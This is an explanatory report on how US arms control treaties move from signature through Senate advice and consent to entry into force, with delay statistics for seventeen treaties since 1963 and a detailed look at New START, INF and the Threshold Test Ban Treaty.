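# Senate Advice and Consent and the Delay Between Signing and Entry into Force of US Arms Treaties

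## The steps between signing a treaty and its entry into force

An arms control treaty is a written agreement in which states accept limits on their weapons. Signing one does not normally make it binding. The Constitution allows the President to make treaties only with the "Advice and Consent" of the Senate, which requires a vote of two-thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force after the Senate has consented, the President has ratified it and the other side has completed its own approval.

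The time between signing and entry into force varies widely. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, took effect within six months of signing. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped the size of underground nuclear tests, took sixteen years. The Senate voted down the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, and START II, a 1993 agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons, never took effect. An agreement between the United States and China on artificial intelligence would go through the same steps if the President chose to make it a treaty.

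New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, went through every step after Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2010) records its passage through committee. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) gives the later votes and the date of entry into force.

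| Step | Who controls it | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The two Presidents | 8 April 2010 |
| Transmittal to the Senate | The US President | 13 May 2010 |
| Committee vote, after hearings | The Foreign Relations Committee | 16 September 2010 |
| Start of floor debate | The Senate majority leader | 14 December 2010 |
| Vote on advice and consent | The Senate, by two-thirds of those present | 22 December 2010 |
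| The other party's approval | The Russian parliament | Late January 2011 |
| US ratification | The US President | 2 February 2011 |
| Exchange of instruments and entry into force | Both governments | 5 February 2011 |

Apart from a few short intervals on the Senate floor, American law sets no time limit for any of these steps.

### Signature and transmittal

Negotiation ends when the treaty is signed. The executive branch runs the talks, so the Senate usually sees a finished text that it can accept or block but cannot easily change. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Prints 106-71*, a 2001 Congressional Research Service study of the Senate's treaty role, treats this as a major obstacle to the "advice" part of advice and consent.

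Only the President can then send the treaty to the Senate. The Secretary of State first submits it to the President with a detailed analysis, and the President forwards both with a letter asking for the Senate's consent. For New START, the package included an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, its protocol and its annexes. The Senate's position is that the United States must interpret a treaty as the President and the Senate both understood it at the time of consent, and the executive branch's explanations are part of the evidence for that understanding. If one administration explains a clause one way, it is therefore hard for a later one to interpret the clause differently.

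The President has no deadline for transmitting a signed treaty to the Senate. Obama transmitted New START 35 days after signing it. Richard Nixon transmitted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international code on how treaties work, nineteen months after the United States signed it in April 1970. His message in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971) is dated 22 November 1971. A President can prevent a treaty from ever binding the United States by never transmitting it. Senators have no legal means of forcing the President to transmit a treaty, but they can apply political pressure. Arthur Rynearson, who drafted treaty conditions for senators, recalls in *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process* that a chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee once threatened to stall diplomatic appointments unless the President sent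 over a particular agreement.

### In committee

The Senate refers every treaty except reciprocal trade agreements to the Foreign Relations Committee. For New START, committee members attended five closed briefings during the 2009 negotiations and held the first of twelve hearings two weeks before the Senate received the treaty. Witnesses included Henry Kissinger, chief negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, and the directors of three nuclear weapons laboratories.

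The committee also prepares the resolution of ratification, which is the document the Senate votes on, and decides which conditions to write into it. Conditions go by several names:

- A reservation changes what the United States is obliged to do, and the other party has to accept it.
- An understanding sets out how the United States reads a provision, without altering it.
- A declaration expresses the Senate's opinion on an issue that the treaty raises.

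Senators may instead propose amendments to the treaty's text, but these need the other party's agreement and can reopen the negotiation. On New START, the committee voted 13 to 6 against an amendment that would have struck language from the preamble. It then approved the resolution 14 to 4, with three understandings, thirteen declarations and ten conditions. One condition required the President to certify, before ratifying, that the treaty did not oblige the United States to give Russia flight data from launches of missile-defence interceptors.

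The committee is not required to do any of this. It usually considers a treaty within a year or two, but if it declines to act, the treaty stays on its calendar indefinitely.

Bills that have not passed when a two-year Congress ends die, but treaties carry over to the next Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. A treaty that the committee has not reported stays with the committee. If the committee has reported a treaty but the Senate has not finished with it, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again. Under the Senate's Rule XXX, work resumes in the new Congress "as if no proceedings had previously been had thereon". The end of a Congress is therefore the closest thing to a deadline in the process, because supporters who miss it need a new committee vote, possibly from different senators. The Senate voted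 on New START less than two weeks before the 111th Congress ended.

Removing a treaty from the Senate requires the President to ask for it back or the Senate to resolve to return it. According to the *Treaties* chapter of Riddick's Senate Procedure, the standard collection of Senate precedents, the Senate removed numerous old treaties in 1937, 1947 and 1952, some dating back to 1910.

### Floor debate and the vote

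After the committee reports a treaty, the treaty must wait one day on the Senate's calendar. The majority leader then arranges when to call it up, and it stays on the calendar until then. New START waited 89 days at this stage, compared with the eight days the Senate then took from the opening of debate to the vote.

Under the full procedure, senators first consider the treaty's text and then, at least a day later, the resolution of ratification. They often agree unanimously to skip the first stage. Debate has no fixed end, so opponents can prolong it until supporters win a cloture vote, which limits the remaining time to 30 hours. The Senate took up a cloture motion on New START on 21 December 2010 (Congressional Record, 2010) and voted on the treaty the next day.

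The Senate's final vote on a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present, but attaching a condition takes only a simple majority. Opponents who cannot defeat a treaty outright may therefore still be able to add a reservation that the other party will refuse. The United States signed income tax treaties with Thailand in 1965 and Brazil in 1967, and the Senate consented to both with reservations. The President or the other government found the terms unacceptable, so neither treaty entered into force.

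New START passed by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed. The Treaty of Versailles, the peace settlement with Germany after the First World War, failed in March 1920 by 49 votes to 35, seven short of the 56 it needed with 84 senators voting. Such formal defeats are rare. The U.S. Senate study notes that the Senate has more often not voted on treaties that lacked support, which leaves them in committee and spares the negotiators a public defeat.

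### Ratification and exchange

Once the Senate consents to a treaty, the President may ratify it by signing a formal document called an instrument of ratification. The Senate has no power to ratify treaties itself, although people commonly say that it does. The name of the document it votes on, the resolution of ratification, probably encourages the mistake. Rynearson describes the Senate's action as necessary but not sufficient, because the President may still decline to ratify.

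The President cannot ratify a treaty without accepting the Senate's conditions, as Stephen Mulligan, a legislative attorney at the Congressional Research Service, explains in *International Law and Agreements* (2023). A President who dislikes the conditions can send the original treaty back to the Senate, renegotiate with the other party, or let the matter drop. There is no deadline for this choice, and the treaty stays unratified if the President does nothing.

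The other party must also ratify the treaty under its own constitution, at a pace that neither the President nor the Senate controls. In Russia, both houses of parliament, the Duma and the Federation Council, must approve it, and they approved New START about a month after the Senate did. Obama signed the American instrument of ratification on 2 February 2011, VOA reported, and three days later Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov exchanged instruments in Munich.

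When two governments exchange instruments of ratification, each must confirm that the other's ratification, including any conditions, is consistent with its own. They then sign a protocol recording the exchange, and a treaty between two parties usually enters into force at that moment. If either side never produces its instrument, the treaty binds neither of them, however large the Senate's majority was. Once the treaty is in force, the President issues a proclamation, which gives legal notice of it inside the United States.

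### What a signatory owes in the meantime

Under Article 18 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. This duty starts at signature and lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not "unduly delayed".

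This requires much less than compliance. In the summer of 2010 neither Washington nor Moscow had to dismantle a launcher or admit an inspector under New START. A rapid build-up designed to make the warhead limit meaningless would plausibly breach Article 18, but the article sets no test for what counts as a breach and provides for no inspections to detect one. Inspections under the original START treaty of 1991 had ended when it expired on 5 December 2009. The two Presidents issued a joint statement that day promising to keep working together "in the spirit of" the old treaty, but for the next fourteen months no treaty gave either side the right to inspect the other's strategic forces.

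The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. The Senate had still not consented when Mulligan wrote in July 2023, more than half a century after Nixon's message. Successive administrations have nonetheless treated much of the convention as customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because they consistently follow them out of a sense of legal obligation. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) quotes a State Department statement that takes this view of "many of the provisions". In a 1971 letter that Nixon enclosed with his message, the Secretary of State called the rule in Article 18 "widely recognized" in customary law.

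Some in Washington disagree about the convention as a whole. Mulligan cites Stephen Rademaker's 2016 testimony to the Foreign Relations Committee, which argued that the Senate believes the convention departs from customary law in important respects. A US administration will therefore usually accept that signing a treaty creates some duty, but it cannot show that the Senate has ever agreed.

### Agreements without the two-thirds vote

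An Article II treaty is an agreement that the President makes under Article II of the Constitution, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. In international law, "treaty" more broadly means any binding agreement between states, and the United States also makes such agreements in two other forms.

An executive agreement binds the United States in international law as an Article II treaty does, but the President joins it without a two-thirds Senate vote. It is a congressional–executive agreement if ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress have authorised or approved it, and a sole executive agreement if it rests only on the President's constitutional powers. Many executive agreements take effect on signature.

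A political commitment is a promise between governments that does not bind them under international law, though a government that breaks one may lose trust and damage its reputation. The State Department must report some of the more important commitments to Congress.

The United States makes most of its binding international agreements without the Senate's advice and consent. The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, cites a State Department count of 702 Article II treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. But most of those agreements were not about arms, and the figures do not show whether the President could have limited a major weapon by executive agreement.

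It is also unclear how much time the route would save. New START took 303 days from signature to entry into force, and the Senate had the treaty for 223 of them. The other 80 days came before transmittal or after the vote, when the pace depended on the President and Russia. How much of the wait for an arms treaty is usually due to the Senate, and could a US–China agreement on AI avoid that part?

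## How long each step has taken since 1963

Senate consideration has usually been the slowest step. The table covers seventeen of the main arms control treaties that the United States signed between 1963 and 2010. Fourteen of them entered into force. Senate consideration took longer than any other step for nine of these, while the longest wait for the other five came after the Senate had voted. Across all seventeen, the median time from signature to entry into force was 1,080 days, or almost three years.

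The last column splits each total into the days from signature to transmittal, from transmittal to the Senate's vote, and from the vote to entry into force.

| Treaty and subject | Signature | Transmittal | Senate vote | Entry into force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban (nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water) | 5 Aug 1963 | *8 Aug 1963* | 24 Sept 1963, 80–19 | 10 Oct 1963 | 3 + 47 + 16 = 66 |
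| Non-Proliferation (spread of nuclear weapons) | 1 July 1968 | *9 July 1968* | 13 Mar 1969, 83–15 | *5 Mar 1970* | 8 + 247 + 357 = 612 |
| Seabed (weapons on the ocean floor) | 11 Feb 1971 | *21 July 1971* | 15 Feb 1972, 83–0 | *18 May 1972* | 160 + 209 + 93 = 462 |
| Biological Weapons | *10 Apr 1972* | *10 Aug 1972* | *16 Dec 1974, 90–0* | *26 Mar 1975* | 122 + 858 + 100 = 1,080 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile, or ABM (missile defences) | 26 May 1972 | *13 June 1972* | 3 Aug 1972, 88–2 | *3 Oct 1972* | 18 + 51 + 61 = 130 |
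| Threshold Test Ban (size of underground tests) | 3 July 1974 | 29 July 1976 | 25 Sept 1990, *98–0* | 11 Dec 1990 | 757 + 5,171 + 77 = 6,005 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions (size of non-weapon blasts) | 28 May 1976 | 29 July 1976 | 25 Sept 1990, *98–0* | 11 Dec 1990 | 62 + 5,171 + 77 = 5,310 |
| SALT II (long-range nuclear weapons) | 18 June 1979 | 25 June 1979 | None | Never | 7, then no vote |
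| INF (intermediate-range missiles) | 8 Dec 1987 | 25 Jan 1988 | 27 May 1988, 93–5 | 1 June 1988 | 48 + 123 + 5 = 176 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE | 19 Nov 1990 | 9 July 1991 | 25 Nov 1991, 90–4 | *9 Nov 1992* | 232 + 139 + 350 = 721 |
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 31 July 1991 | 25 Nov 1991 | 1 Oct 1992, 93–6 | 5 Dec 1994 | 117 + 311 + 795 = 1,223 |
| Open Skies (unarmed observation flights) | 24 Mar 1992 | 12 Aug 1992 | 6 Aug 1993, *no roll call* | *1 Jan 2002* | 141 + 359 + 3,070 = 3,570 |
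| START II (long-range nuclear weapons) | 3 Jan 1993 | 15 Jan 1993 | 26 Jan 1996, 87–4 | Never | 12 + 1,106, then never in force |
| Chemical Weapons | 13 Jan 1993 | 23 Nov 1993 | 24 Apr 1997, 74–26 | 29 Apr 1997 | 314 + 1,248 + 5 = 1,567 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (all nuclear explosions) | 24 Sept 1996 | 22 Sept 1997 | 13 Oct 1999, 48–51 | Never | 363 + 751, then rejected |
| Moscow (strategic warheads) | 24 May 2002 | *20 June 2002* | 6 Mar 2003, 95–0 | 1 June 2003 | 27 + 259 + 87 = 373 |
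| New START (strategic warheads and launchers) | 8 Apr 2010 | 13 May 2010 | 22 Dec 2010, 71–26 | 5 Feb 2011 | 35 + 223 + 45 = 303 |

Entries in italics are the commonly published ones. The sources named in this section and the last support the rest.

### Where the sources disagree

Most of the dates come from two Congressional Research Service publications: *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study prepared for the Senate, and *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022), a catalogue of agreements. Both contain errors. The 2001 study gives the votes on both the Seabed and ABM treaties as 83 to 17, but the roll call in Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 460* shows no votes against the Seabed Treaty, and the U.S. Army's *SMDC History* reports 88 to 2 for the ABM Treaty. The study also gives 81 votes for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Voteview's *91st Congress >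 Senate > Vote 16* lists 83. The 2022 catalogue dates the signing of New START to 10 April 2010, two days after it took place.

The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the Senate's vote on the Limited Test Ban Treaty to 23 September 1963, a day earlier than Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 133*. Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 619* dates the START II vote to 26 January 1996, and President Clinton welcomed the result that day in his *Statement on Senate Ratification of the START II Nuclear Arms Reduction Treaty* (1996). Some accounts put the START II vote in September 1996, which would add about eight months to the Senate's share of the wait.

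Several other entries come from official records. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* gives the first and last dates for the Limited Test Ban, and a U.S. Department of State analysis gives the signing date of the ABM Treaty. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) gives the vote count for START I, and Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00043* gives the count for the Moscow Treaty. Clinton's letter sending the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate (White House, 1997) is dated 22 September, and the Senate referred the treaty to committee the next day.

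### The INF Treaty: 176 days

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. Reagan transmitted it to the Senate 48 days later, on 25 January 1988. The Foreign Relations Committee took 80 days to report it, and the Senate approved it 43 days after that, on 27 May. The Senate spent nine days debating it on the floor, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START to the Floor!* (2010).

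Reagan exchanged instruments of ratification in Moscow on 1 June, five days after the vote, as he told senators in a letter held by the Reagan Library (1988), and the treaty entered into force. This was one of the quickest cases, taking 176 days in total (48 + 123 + 5), and the Senate accounted for 70 per cent of that time.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: 6,005 days

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974 and planned for it to take effect on 31 March 1976, but by that day the President had not yet sent it to the Senate. The White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976) explained that the administration would wait until the two governments had agreed on a companion treaty covering peaceful nuclear explosions. They signed the companion treaty on 28 May 1976, and Gerald Ford sent both to the Senate on 29 July (White House, 1976), 757 days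 after the first signing. That is more than four times as long as the INF Treaty took from signing to entry into force.

A week later, American officials handed the Soviet ambassador a note about the two treaties that read, "We cannot predict how much time the ratification process will require," according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 196181 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. The Senate consented on 25 September 1990, 5,171 days after transmittal. The treaty entered into force 77 days later, on 11 December, according to the Arms Control Association.

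The package before the Senate changed during those fourteen years. The two governments signed new verification protocols in June 1990, and President George H. W. Bush submitted them on 28 June. The Senate approved the treaties and the protocols together 89 days later. Counted from 28 June, this would be one of the quickest Senate decisions in the table.

### Why treaties that never took effect stay in the count

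SALT II, START II and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty never entered into force, so they have no end date. Leaving them out would limit the figures to successful treaties, but a government about to sign a treaty does not know whether it will succeed. The median delay for the fourteen treaties that entered into force is 667 days. Including the other three raises the median by more than a year.

Statisticians treat cases like these as unfinished waits, where only a minimum length is available:

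- SALT II waited at least 21 years. The Senate ordered its return to the President in October 2000, as the Congressional Research Service study notes.
- START II waited more than nine years, until Vladimir Putin declared in June 2002 that Russia was no longer bound by its signature. The date is in the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II* (2020).
- The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has been waiting since 1996.

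Each of these minimums is longer than 1,080 days, so the three treaties belong in the slower half of the list whatever happens to them, and the median stays the same. A mean cannot be calculated for the full list because that requires a length for every wait. Even for the fourteen finished cases, the mean of 1,543 days is misleading. It is more than twice their median, mainly because the two test treaties of the 1970s each took over fourteen years.

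Out of all seventeen treaties:

- 4 were in force within one year (24 per cent): the Limited Test Ban, ABM, INF and New START treaties. The Moscow Treaty missed by eight days.
- 8 were in force within two years (47 per cent).
- 11 were in force within five years (65 per cent).

With so few cases, one treaty moves each share by six percentage points. The median also depends on which treaties are counted. The median treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention, and the treaties on either side of it took 721 and 1,223 days. Including the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the Senate approved 88 to 0 within three months of signature, would lower the median to about 900 days.

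A treaty on AI between the United States and China would have only two parties, so the closest precedents are the nine treaties that Washington made with Moscow alone. Four entered into force 130 to 373 days after signing. START I took 1,223 days, the two test treaties took more than fourteen years, and SALT II and START II never entered into force. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a two-party treaty that is not in force within about a year can take many years.

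### How much of the wait belongs to the Senate

The median time from signature to transmittal is 62 days. The median from transmittal to Senate approval is 311 days, including SALT II and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate never approved. For the fifteen treaties the Senate did approve, the median from the vote to entry into force is 87 days, including START II, which never entered into force. Among treaties that entered into force, the President's step, from signature to transmittal, was never the longest of the three.

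The fourteen treaties that took effect spent two-thirds of their combined wait between signing and entry into force in the Senate. This share depends heavily on the Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions treaties, which were both before the Senate for the same fourteen years. Without them, it falls to 40 per cent. For the other twelve treaties, 48 per cent of the combined wait came after the Senate vote, mostly because Open Skies waited eight years for enough other countries to ratify it.

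These figures show where a treaty was, but not always who was delaying it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty spent 247 days in the Senate. In the autumn of 1968, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, Richard Nixon opposed ratifying it. As President he changed course, and on 5 February he asked for prompt action in his *Message to the Senate Requesting Advice and Consent to Ratification* (1969). The Senate voted 36 days later.

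Jimmy Carter likewise asked senators to postpone SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush asked them to take it up again. START I was already before the Senate when the Soviet Union broke up, so the administration had to negotiate a protocol with four successor states. It submitted the protocol in June 1992, and the Senate approved both the treaty and the protocol 104 days later.

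The time between the Senate vote and entry into force can also be misleading, because the start date of a treaty with many parties depends on how many other states have ratified it. Nixon was still hoping for the necessary number of ratifications when he signed the American instrument for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to his *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification*. By contrast, when the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, enough other countries had already ratified it that it was due to take effect five days later, on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States.

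### How often the Senate refuses

Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, reviewed the Senate's record of refusing treaties while Congress debated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Some opponents of that agreement argued that Congress had often rejected or altered international agreements. One analyst counted 22 treaties voted down in American history and another 108 blocked without a vote. Many of them concerned trade and other economic matters.

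Woolf (2015), in *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, looked only at agreements affecting American weapons programmes or military activities. She counted around 20 in 60 years. The Senate voted down one, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. On three other occasions it did not vote on a treaty that it would probably have rejected:

- SALT II, which the Foreign Relations Committee reported favourably in November 1979 but the full Senate never took up.
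- The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose supporters postponed a vote planned for September 1996 because they were unsure of winning. The Senate approved it seven months later with nearly 30 conditions.
- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate approved after the two governments had negotiated new verification terms.

Only two of the four treaties therefore failed for good in the Senate. START II is not among them, because the Senate approved it. Woolf also found that the Threshold Test Ban was the only one of the four for which the United States reopened negotiations to meet senators' concerns. Waiting for a different Senate or adding conditions has been more common than changing the text.

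### Treaties that never reach the Senate

Presidents choose which agreements to sign and send to the Senate, and they can hold back those they expect to lose, so a low rejection rate does not prove that the Senate is easy to satisfy. In 1995 Clinton wanted to send the Senate the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and 26 co-sponsors introduced a resolution urging him not to. Clinton did not submit the convention, so it never appeared in the Senate's record as a defeat.

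For *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*, the political scientists Judith Kelley and Jon Pevehouse looked for treaties that presidents had signed but never sent to the Senate. No complete list existed, so they searched several treaty databases and checked the results with the State Department. They found 32 among 352 treaties with three or more parties. One was the 2003 tobacco control convention. As a senator, Barack Obama had urged George W. Bush to submit it, but as president he had not done so himself by 2012.

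Even this list omits agreements that a President never negotiated or signed because the Senate seemed likely to oppose them. The United States has not signed the 1997 landmine ban or the 2008 cluster munitions ban, but administrations had military objections to both, so it is hard to tell how much the prospect of a Senate vote mattered.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Presidents have put some easier commitments, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, into executive agreements, which leaves more demanding ones for the Senate. George W. Bush at first planned to cut strategic warheads without a treaty, but he signed the Moscow Treaty because Russia insisted on a formal document, according to the Congressional Research Service catalogue. The Senate approved it by 95 to 0, so without Russia's insistence the table would be missing one of the Senate's easiest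 approvals.

On balance, the record probably overstates the chance that the Senate would approve a randomly chosen agreement, though by an unknown amount.

### What statistical studies find

Kelley and Pevehouse also studied what delays treaties, using 352 treaties that date from after 1945 and were still awaiting transmittal or approval in 1967 or later. Presidents took 1.8 years on average to transmit them to the Senate, and one wait lasted 43 years. About three-quarters were eventually ratified.

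The authors modelled each step separately, estimating how quickly a treaty that was still waiting would move on. They argue that floor time is scarce and that presidents and senators would often rather spend it on domestic laws. A treaty with enough votes can therefore still stall. The main estimates are:

- **The President's majority.** When the President's party held about 8 percentage points more of the seats in Congress, transmittal took over 25 per cent longer, or roughly an extra year.
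- **The President's party.** Republican presidents took about two years longer than Democrats to transmit a treaty.
- **The committee chair.** A markedly more conservative chair (by one standard deviation) lengthened the Senate's step by nearly 50 per cent, or about two and a half years.
- **The calendar.** Treaties moved about 40 per cent faster through the Senate when a first-term President was up for re-election. In the last year of a second term, the time fell by more than half.
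- **New laws.** A treaty that needed domestic legislation to carry it out took about 55 per cent longer in the Senate, or more than two extra years.

The finding on majorities is surprising because a President with many allies in Congress should win approval more easily. The paper's explanation is that such a President can also pass major domestic laws and does not want to use up the Senate's time on treaties. The estimate is robust for transmittal but not for the Senate's own step.

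Other estimates are based on little evidence. The data include only three final years of a president's second term, and in one of them, 2008, a member of the committee's staff used a quiet period to clear a backlog of treaties.

The sample also leaves out every two-party treaty, including INF, both START treaties and anything that resembles a US–China agreement. The study excluded these because 88 per cent of them are routine agreements on subjects such as tax and extradition, which the Senate often approves in batches. Arms control makes up less than a tenth of the observations. In two of the three models of the Senate's step, arms treaties moved somewhat faster than environmental ones, but the evidence is weak. The results are therefore a better guide to how a shortage of Senate time delays treaties in general than to the likely wait for a major arms treaty.

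Earlier research gives more weight to opposition. In a study of many treaties over time, Glen Krutz and Jeffrey Peake (2009) treat political opposition in the Senate as a major obstacle. David Auerswald and Forrest Maltzman (2003) found that conservative Senates, and the senators whose votes decide the outcome, systematically use reservations. James DeLaet and James Scott (2006) studied arms control votes from 1960 to 2001 and found Republicans more reluctant to support the treaties. The vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention fits their finding, since all 26 senators who opposed it were Republicans, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*, although 29 Republicans voted for it.

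### Fewer treaties and narrower margins

Kelley and Pevehouse found that the United States signed at least four treaties with three or more parties every year until 2003, but only one in each of three later years and none in 2008. In 2010, for the first time in their data, the Senate approved no such treaties. Their count excludes two-party treaties such as New START, which the Senate approved that December.

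The timing of that vote was contested. In *Treaty Ratification During Lame Duck Sessions* (2010), Matthew Spalding and Anna Leutheuser of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, listed 34 major treaties since 1940. They found none that the Senate had approved in a session between an election and the arrival of the new Congress, and argued that approving New START in one would break a precedent. Their list omits the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved on 16 December 1974, during one of the sessions they name.

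The Senate can still act quickly on some security treaties. In 2003 it approved the admission of new NATO members within about two months of signature. But Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican who had chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, complained in 2009 that treaties now needed nearly unanimous support. Senate leaders were unwilling to spend the floor time needed to overcome a few determined opponents.

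Senate votes on major arms treaties have also become closer. In every recorded vote in the table before 1997, at least 80 per cent of voting senators were in favour. Of the four treaties voted on since then, only the Moscow Treaty reached that level. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty failed, the Chemical Weapons Convention passed with seven votes to spare, and New START passed with six. The Congressional Research Service catalogue, updated in April 2022, lists no treaty limiting American weapons that the United States signed after New START.

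## What makes Senate approval fast: the INF Treaty and other quick votes

The Senate approved the INF Treaty in 123 days and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1,248. To get a treaty through quickly, its supporters need two-thirds of the votes, a place on the Senate's calendar, and terms that satisfy doubtful senators without reopening talks with the other government.

### The arithmetic of two-thirds

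If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, and 34 senators can block it. Only the senators present count, so a treaty passes if it gets at least two votes in favour for every vote against. An opponent who stays away helps the treaty as much as two extra supporters would.

No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a President almost always needs votes from the other side. Republicans had a majority of 53 to 47 before the elections of November 2026. Democrats will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44 when the new Senate meets in January 2027, according to Kondik (2026), in *The New Shape of the Senate*. If every senator votes:

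- A treaty that all the Democrats support will need 11 of the 44 Republicans.
- A treaty that all the Republicans support will need 23 of the 56 Democrats.
- Either party will have enough senators to block a treaty without any help from the other.

Past votes give some idea of how hard it would be to find 11 Republicans. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) lists each party's support for the main arms treaties. Of the Republicans who voted on New START, 32 per cent supported it. The same share of 44 Republicans would give 14 votes, for a total of 70. Only 7 per cent supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would give three votes, for a total of 59.

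Democratic presidents signed both of those treaties, but Donald Trump will be President until January 2029. At least 98 per cent of voting Democrats have supported every Republican president's arms treaty since the ABM Treaty of 1972. If that pattern held, Trump would need only about a dozen Republican senators. But the most recent of those votes was in 2003, and the parties have since moved further apart.

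### Who controls the calendar

The chair of the Foreign Relations Committee decides whether and when to hold hearings on a treaty. Other committees, such as Armed Services and Intelligence, can hold their own hearings and send their opinions, but only Foreign Relations drafts the resolution of ratification.

The majority leader then decides when to bring the treaty to the floor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that Senate rules allow no debate on the motion to take up a treaty, so opponents cannot delay that motion by refusing to end debate, as they can with most bills. A leader with a simple majority can therefore start debate on the treaty at any time. The motion to take up New START passed by 66 votes to 32, with support from nine Republicans.

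Ending the debate is harder because cloture takes 60 votes and the Senate must wait two days between the request and the vote. Leaders usually prefer to agree on a timetable with the minority, which gives a few determined opponents bargaining power. In December 2010, Senator Jim DeMint threatened to have all 356 pages of New START and its supporting documents read aloud in the Senate, which would have taken up to twelve hours, but he later backed down.

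*An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior* includes the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea among the treaties that stalled despite having enough votes. Bill Clinton transmitted it to the Senate in 1994, and three administrations listed it as a priority. By one 2009 account, more than two-thirds of senators supported it, but the Senate had still not voted on it when the study appeared.

From January 2027, Democrats will choose both the committee chair and the majority leader. If Trump signs an arms treaty after that, he will depend on the opposing party to schedule it, as Ronald Reagan did in 1988.

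### INF: the quarrel over an older treaty

Reagan sent the INF Treaty to the Senate on 25 January 1988. Democrats held the majority, and nearly all of them supported the treaty, including Robert Byrd, the majority leader. Three committees examined it: Foreign Relations under Claiborne Pell, Armed Services under Sam Nunn, and Intelligence under David Boren. Their most serious disagreement with the administration was about the ABM Treaty of 1972.

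The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building a nationwide missile defence. Reagan announced in 1983 that he wanted one. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defences that used new technologies. Until then, the executive branch had described the treaty differently for thirteen years.

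Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, based the new interpretation on internal American records of the negotiations, which senators had not seen in 1972. He also argued that a President could ignore much of what officials had told the Senate at the time. In the final version of this argument, an explanation from officials bound the President only if the Senate had "generally understood" it, "clearly intended" it and "relied upon" it.

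Joseph Biden, then a senator, and John Ritch, a committee official, argue in *The Treaty Power* that hardly any explanation could pass the White House's three-part test. Senators spend little time on points that everyone accepts, so those points would be the hardest to prove and the easiest to reinterpret. To protect itself, the Senate would have to write its understanding of each provision into a formal condition, which could paralyse treaty-making. Biden and Ritch were on one side of this dispute, but they take the test from the White House's own letter to the committee.

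The quarrel slowed down the INF Treaty. If the negotiating record could change what a treaty meant, senators wanted to read it first, so they demanded the full record of the INF talks. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes compiling it as a huge and tedious job and expresses doubt that any senator ever reviewed it.

In February 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz tried to end the argument by assuring Byrd and Nunn in a letter that officials' testimony on the INF Treaty was "authoritative" and that no later administration could reinterpret it (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Five weeks later, on 17 March, the White House counsel sent the committee a letter defending the three-part test.

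The Foreign Relations Committee responded by adding a condition, later known as the Biden Condition, to the resolution of ratification. The condition made the Senate's position on shared understanding part of the terms of consent. Evidence of that understanding would come first from the treaty's text and the resolution, then from the administration's authoritative explanations. A President who wanted to adopt a different interpretation would need either the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol, or a new law.

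The condition also states that it is based on the Constitution. Without those words, a later administration could have argued that the rules applied only to treaties for which the Senate had written them down. That argument would have weakened the Senate's case on the ABM Treaty, which had no such condition.

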